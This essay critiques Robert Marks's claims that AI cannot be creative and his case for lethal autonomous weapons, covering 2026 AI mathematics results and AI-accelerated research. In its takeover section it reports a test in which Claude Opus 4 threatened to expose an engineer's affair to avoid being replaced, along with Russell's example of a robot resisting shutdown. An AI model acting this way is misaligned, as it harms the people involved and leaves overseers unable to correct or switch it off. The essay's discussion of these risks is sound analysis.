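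Since then AI has solved many open problems. In July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, Anthropic's model Claude Fable found on its own a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column called them a "deluge" of 377 proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

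The Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on Marks's list, dates from 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found "working with Claude" (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026).

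Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It found a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, meaning any match between them has a crease or corner somewhere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), OpenAI published six papers dated December 4, and a build report shows that Lean accepted the central theorem.

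By the standard Marks set in 2025, AI has been creative. He can fairly point out that Alpöge helped with the Riemann proof, and that Mind Matters' *Measuring Machine Intelligence Using Turing Test 2.0* (2025) called for a breakthrough that did not depend on "human scaffolding". But this objection is weaker against the Jacobian counterexample, or against the results that OpenAI's model produced from a single prompt. Those problems weren't on his short list, but his reason for choosing open problems applies equally to them.

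Marks had begun asking for more even before these results appeared. After an OpenAI model's unit distance result in May 2026, he held out for a flash of genius. Yet in the conversation with Mappouras, his first example of a suitable achievement was Hannah Cairo's disproof, at 17, of a 40-year-old conjecture. The model had also found a counterexample, and on an older problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, so it's hard to see why Cairo's result would be good enough and the model's would not.

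### What Marks could say in reply

His best reply may be that these proofs recombine what people had already worked out. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) partly supports this. It calls AI's results up to that summer relatively low-hanging fruit, because none of them needed an extensive new theory. One counterexample came from applying algebraic number theory to a problem that specialists in that field had little reason to study. Similarly, one of OpenAI's two routes to its four-dimensional result uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted to see the research program succeed.

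But recombination is also how people do mathematics. Marks cites Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, and says that creativity lay in what Newton added. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* likewise treats choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. The statement certifying the Riemann proof also anticipates explanations of the proof's "new ideas".

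Marks also classes all mathematical proofs as algorithmic, which would make them something computers can produce. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Marks is right in the sense that a program can check such a list and could in principle find any proof by going through every possible list. But an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols, so nobody finds interesting proofs this way. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought it "highly unlikely" that Claude Fable had found its Jacobian counterexample by brute force.

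This reply would also weaken Marks's own case. If proving theorems is algorithmic and therefore not creative, then Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was not creative either, although Marks used it as an example of what AI would have to match. He also could no longer rely on Penrose, whose argument depends on mathematicians seeing truths that no algorithm can reach.

Another possible reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models to be general, so a model that proves a theorem or explains Go is still doing what its makers intended. That is true, whereas AlphaGo would be doing something its makers did not intend if it played checkers. But the more a company trains a model to do, the less could count as going beyond its training. A mathematics student who proves a new theorem is also doing what her teachers trained her to do, and people don't usually deny that she is creative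 for that reason.

That leaves the flash of genius, which Marks describes as a solution that pops into someone's head from nowhere, as when Nikola Tesla thought of a motor while out walking and drew it in the dirt. He mentions that American patent law once required such a flash but no longer does. Congress dropped the idea in 1952, when it provided that how someone makes an invention should not count against a patent. If the flash is a feeling, we can't tell from a machine's output whether the machine had one, and the question is then about consciousness. If the flash is an unexpected idea whose source the inventor can't trace, researchers often can't trace the source of a model's ideas either.

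The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs were always a residue of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. The Lean code for the Riemann proof was complete, but Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, dated November 22, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. People therefore still have work to do. But Collas's argument is about the purpose of mathematics, and it does not show that AI cannot be creative, because a proof can be original before anyone understands it.

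### A test that a machine could pass

Mappouras wanted to avoid a definition that made success impossible. Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, divides a system's information into functional information, which it can already use to do something, and non-functional information, which it has but can't yet use. A system shows general intelligence if it turns some of the second kind into the first. His test has three rules:

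- The information needed for a new task must already be somewhere in the system.
- The system must not yet be able to use that information.
- The tester may tell the system whether it has passed or failed, but nothing more.

For example, a system might be able to search a list one item at a time and have the information that a certain list is in alphabetical order. To pass, it would have to work out for itself that it can start in the middle and discard half the list at each step. It must also be able to do this again later, to rule out a lucky guess. A system needs to succeed on only one task to pass.

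Mappouras found that the chatbots of 2025 failed. They could describe exactly where a clock's hands point at 6:30, but when he asked for a picture, they tended to draw a clock set close to ten past ten, the time on most clocks in advertisements. He and Marks expected companies to correct such errors with more training, which would break the third rule.

The 2026 proofs come close to passing, though this is debatable. Nobody could have given the models the solutions. But a model that works with Lean receives error messages, which give it more information than "pass" or "fail". Solving a problem also doesn't normally change a model's weights, so in a new session it would have to find the proof again or read it from a file, as a mathematician might consult notes. Whether that counts as keeping the new ability depends on whether the files are part of the system.

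Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, had proposed a simpler alternative in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). A human judge asks for a certain kind of work and sets conditions, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the judge finds that the work meets the conditions, and the judge can keep making them harder. Current chatbots do well at requests like this one, but they might still disappoint a judge who asked for a novel as good as Flannery O'Connor's, which is the kind of work Bringsjord had in mind.

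Tests like these can come out either way, and so could the one Marks proposed in 2025. If he now says that solving open problems doesn't count, he needs to name an output that would count. Otherwise, "AI will never be creative" no longer predicts anything about what AI will produce.

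## Why does he reject fears of an AI takeover and still want lethal AI?

Marks dismisses fears of an AI takeover because he thinks computers can't be creative. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence by designing better AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking feared that such a system would redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. Marks replies in Salvo that superintelligence is a myth because writing better AI takes creativity, which no computer has.

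In his view, AI can then be dangerous in only two ways. It may meet a situation that nobody planned for, as when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, or an evil person may control it. He compares it to electricity, which we manage with laws, standards and good practice, though frayed wires still burn down houses. He can dismiss a takeover and also urge the United States to build AI weapons because, if AI is only a tool, the important question is who has the better tools.

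### Does better AI require creativity?

In *Will AI Take Over Humanity?* (The Science Dilemma, June 2025), an interviewer asked Marks whether AI would ever reach superintelligence. He answered "Absolutely not," for the same reason. He promised to "repent" if AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, naming the Riemann hypothesis first. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude 17 months later, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it.

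Even if Marks took back that test, improving AI may not require creativity in his sense. He considers AlphaGo no more creative than a Roomba, yet AlphaGo improved by playing against itself until it could beat the best human players. Much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and keeping the changes that raise a score, and a program can do these things without being creative in that sense.

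There is now evidence that AI speeds up its own development. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models write and test programs, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations in Gemini's training, cutting the training time by 1 percent. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, used internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders must take the estimate largely on trust. On November 10, in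 its amended S-1 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, though it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Even if METR's estimate is right, a doubling of speed is not a singularity. It might be a one-time gain, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones. But Marks wrote in 2020 that computer programs will never "write smarter AI software", with no exception for slow improvement or human help.

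Another of his arguments doesn't depend on creativity. In Mind Matters News' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a January podcast, he said that exponential growth never lasts and that AI's curve must eventually level out, though he didn't know when or how. He is right that the growth can't continue forever, since chips and electricity are limited. But AI could level out far above human ability, so his argument is reassuring only if we have some idea of where it will stop.

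### Competence and consciousness

Marks often discusses a takeover together with the idea that machines will become conscious, but the researchers who worry most about AI don't rely on that idea. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". His example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a capable enough robot would try to prevent that, even if it felt nothing and nobody had programmed it to protect itself.

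Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a longer argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say companies can't choose exactly what an AI will end up pursuing, because they train it rather than design it piece by piece. Training on hard tasks favors systems that keep working toward a result and find ways around obstacles. If such a system became much more capable than people and pursued something we didn't want, we would be one of the obstacles. "Pursuing" here describes behavior, in the same way that a chess program protects its queen and wins the game whether or not it wants anything.

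This argument is open to dispute, since nobody has shown that training must produce goals that conflict with ours, or that a system could gain enough power before people stopped it. But no step requires AI to feel anything, and every step is compatible with Marks's premise that computers only run algorithms. Marks would have to classify such a takeover as an accident, because nobody intended it. He therefore still needs a reason to think that AI accidents will stay as manageable as house fires, since Russell's robot, unlike a frayed wire, would try to keep people from switching it off.

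Marks has discussed one test that bears on fears of a takeover, which Anthropic reported in May 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company. It received emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Marks told The Science Dilemma that this was "just fiction", because the testers had made up the scenario and Claude had learned from stories such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills astronauts. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But nobody had asked Claude to write a story, and a model with access to a real email account could blackmail a real person even if it copied the plot from a novel.

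Marks also asked ChatGPT what it would do if someone shut down every copy of it. It answered that it would have no response, since it has no feelings. This is odd evidence, because Marks argues that printing "I love you" shows nothing about what a computer feels. ChatGPT's answer also doesn't show what the system would do, which is Russell's worry.

### The argument for lethal AI

By lethal AI, Marks means weapons that use AI to find or attack targets, with or without a human in control. His case for them in *The Case for Killer Robots* starts with the history of war. His Uncle Junior, a paratrooper, had trained to jump into Japan, but the atomic bombs ended the war first. Marks puts the deaths from the two bombs at about 226,000, and cites the historian Philip Jenkins's estimate that an invasion would have led to about ten million. Historians still argue over whether Japan would have surrendered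 without the bombs or an invasion. Marks concludes that a country that falls behind in military technology will lose wars or prolong them.

He argues that China, Russia and Iran are pursuing AI and will not give up its military uses, whatever treaties they sign. He quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the nation leading in AI "will be the ruler of the world". He concludes that the United States must also develop lethal AI, to defend itself and deter attacks.

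His main example of deterrence is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Marks received a Navy research grant related to it in 1988, while some of his colleagues at the University of Washington refused to take part. He believes the program frightened Soviet leaders and helped end the Cold War. Historians disagree about how much it mattered, and the United States never deployed the system. Arms control also succeeded in the same period, when Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let inspectors verify compliance.

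Marks also argues that AI can spare civilians. The bombing of Dresden in 1945 killed more than 20,000 people, whereas an accurate missile can destroy a military target without destroying the neighborhood around it. This is a good argument for precise weapons but a weaker one for autonomous weapons, because a person can choose the target and leave only the steering to a computer.

Marks wants people to supervise lethal AI whenever they can. In *No to an AI President* (Marks, 2024), he writes that AI "is and will remain clueless" about command. But he makes an exception when events move too fast, as when many supersonic missiles attack a ship at once. More than thirty countries already had defensive systems for such emergencies when his book appeared. He also makes an exception when communication fails, as it often does underwater.

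The exception for speed could grow, because if one side's weapons react in milliseconds, the other side has a reason to take its own operators out of the decision. An arms race in lethal AI would therefore create more of the situations in which Marks says people can't supervise the weapons.

In interviews, he has been more cautious about letting weapons act alone after they lose contact with their operators. In August 2020, he discussed the American drone that had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani that January on a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He asked what the operators should have done if someone had jammed their link to the drone. According to ITIF's *The Case for Killer Robots, With Robert Marks*, he thought letting it continue on its own would probably have been unwise, and calling off the mission might have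 been better.

### What happens when the enemy changes the pattern

Marks's technical warnings about AI weapons are more persuasive than his history. He calls a problem "AI ergodic" if past examples are a usable guide to future cases, and says trained AI works only on such problems. A network trained on pictures of sumo wrestlers and basketball players can classify athletes it has never seen, because they look much like the earlier ones, but a network trained on caterpillars won't recognize the butterflies they become.

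The rules staying the same is not enough. A coin has the same chance of landing heads on every toss, but earlier tosses don't help anyone predict the next one, so Marks says that coin tossing isn't AI ergodic. (This differs from the usual mathematical meaning. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are a standard example of an ergodic process, because the share of heads over a long run settles at one half.)

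War makes matters worse because an enemy will deliberately make the future unlike the past. In the Second World War, the Allies used inflatable and wooden tanks to fool German aerial reconnaissance. An AI system that has learned what tanks look like could be fooled the same way. Marks contrasts this with self-driving cars, which engineers can test on ordinary highways that change little and where hardly anyone is trying to make them crash. Engineers have few wars in which to test a weapon, and the next enemy will study how it works. This is a strong reason for human supervision, especially when an enemy has just jammed communications.

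He used the same idea to explain DeepMind's success at Go, a game whose rules never change. He added that the company had "yet to show notable success" in applying its game-playing technology elsewhere and had lost $570 million in 2018. That remark soon looked dated, because in late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold won the main contest for predicting protein shapes by a wide margin. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Donald Wunsch, an engineer who had endorsed Marks's book, told him in the January 2026 podcast from Mind Matters News that he thinks people will live longer because of AlphaFold.

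Marks could reply that AlphaFold didn't learn by playing against itself, as AlphaGo did. Its success also fits his theory rather well. Proteins always obey the same physics, and there is no opponent using deception, so known structures are a good guide to unknown ones.

### A million cases from twenty conditions

A contingency is a situation that a system may encounter in use, whether or not its designers foresaw it. Marks argues that when a system's complexity grows steadily, the number of contingencies can grow exponentially. He developed the idea with Samuel Haug and William Dembski in *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (2022), an IEEE journal paper that applies it to artificial general intelligence.

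Suppose a weapon's correct action depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether civilians are nearby and whether the radio works. If all 20 conditions interact, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible cases. Testing one case per second would take 12 days. With 40 conditions, it would take almost 35,000 years.

If the 20 conditions form ten separate pairs, and no pair affects any other, the designers need to check only 40 cases, four for each pair. Marks therefore prefers weapons with narrow missions, and systems in which people choose among many simple functions. He gives the US Navy's Aegis combat system as an example. He also cites Rice's theorem as a reason not to expect a program that can do all the checking.

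These numbers are the worst case. Many combinations don't change the correct action, and a system that has learned a general rule can apply it to cases that weren't in its tests. People also drive through millions of combinations of weather, traffic and road conditions without having practiced each one. So the growth of contingencies doesn't show that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

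It is still a good reason to expect surprises from complex AI, which makes the worries of Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares more plausible. A general-purpose AI agent that can write code, send email and spend money is much closer to 20 conditions acting together than to ten separate pairs. Marks treats this as an engineering problem. He describes German torpedoes that steered toward the noise of ships' engines and could turn around and sink the submarine that had fired them. Engineers fixed this by keeping the sensor off until the torpedo was far enough away. That method works if people can recover from the first failure and correct the design, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they could do so with superintelligence.

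### Should governments ban autonomous weapons?

In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power and discretion to kill people "morally repugnant" and said that international law should ban them. Marks told ITIF that many people would call war itself repugnant, but that war is unavoidable because humanity is fallen, and that fighting evil in a just war is necessary. This answers pacifists, but Guterres was objecting to machines deciding whom to kill, and a country can fight a just war without letting them do so.

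*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes a fuller case for a ban. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from soldiers and would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a person from killing. Marks can hardly dispute the point about compassion, because he says AI will never have compassion or understanding, so his own thesis is one of the better arguments for a ban. He could reply with an argument from Rob Atkinson, who interviewed him for ITIF, that soldiers get tired, carry biases and sometimes murder prisoners, whereas robots follow their code.

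*Losing Humanity* also asked whom a court could hold responsible for an unlawful killing. Marks says AI has no more ethics than a toaster, so responsibility belongs to the people who program, test and use it. But he also says that no one can foresee every contingency, and that an unexpected result is an accident unless carelessness or stupidity caused it. Together, these claims imply that an autonomous weapon could kill a family without anyone being to blame. Accidents happen with ordinary weapons too, but Marks's arithmetic suggests they will be more common with complex ones.

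The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to hand over the decision to kill to machines, because a human being should judge whether each use of lethal force is legitimate. Better engineering wouldn't remove this objection. Marks would say that the programmer and commander have already made the decision. On Asaro's view, they have only approved a general rule, perhaps months earlier, and nobody has considered the particular person the weapon kills.

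Marks's strongest reply is that AI weapons are harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear ones. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, but AI software is cheap and easy to copy, and a drone that waits for a human command may look the same as one that doesn't. His example of a Connecticut teenager who armed a drone for about $500 is less convincing. The teenager fired it by remote control, so the example shows only that remote-controlled armed drones are cheap.

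He also argues that dictators ignore treaties. In the 2022 interview *Robert J. Marks* (Mind Matters News), he asked whether the rulers of North Korea and Syria would obey bans on nuclear or biological weapons. They might not, but a treaty can restrain most countries even if a few break it. Marks himself notes in his book that the major powers have not used chemical or biological weapons against each other on the battlefield since the First World War.

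Land mines give some support to both sides. Marks counts them as simple autonomous weapons, since no person decides when one explodes. More than 160 countries joined a 1997 treaty banning the kind that targets people, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw.

A narrower ban would avoid some of Marks's objections. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and restricting the rest. Under that proposal, navies could still shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which is Marks's best example of a job too fast for people. Checking what the software does would still be a problem.

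Guterres asked governments in 2023 to agree on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Their talks in Geneva, which began in 2014, work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. The latest mandate for the talks ran until a review conference in November 2026. A year before that conference, more than 150 countries backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it, which made a treaty by the deadline very unlikely. The Pentagon's policy, revised in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and before deployment. The policy is close to what Marks recommends, though it doesn't set one level of human control for every weapon.
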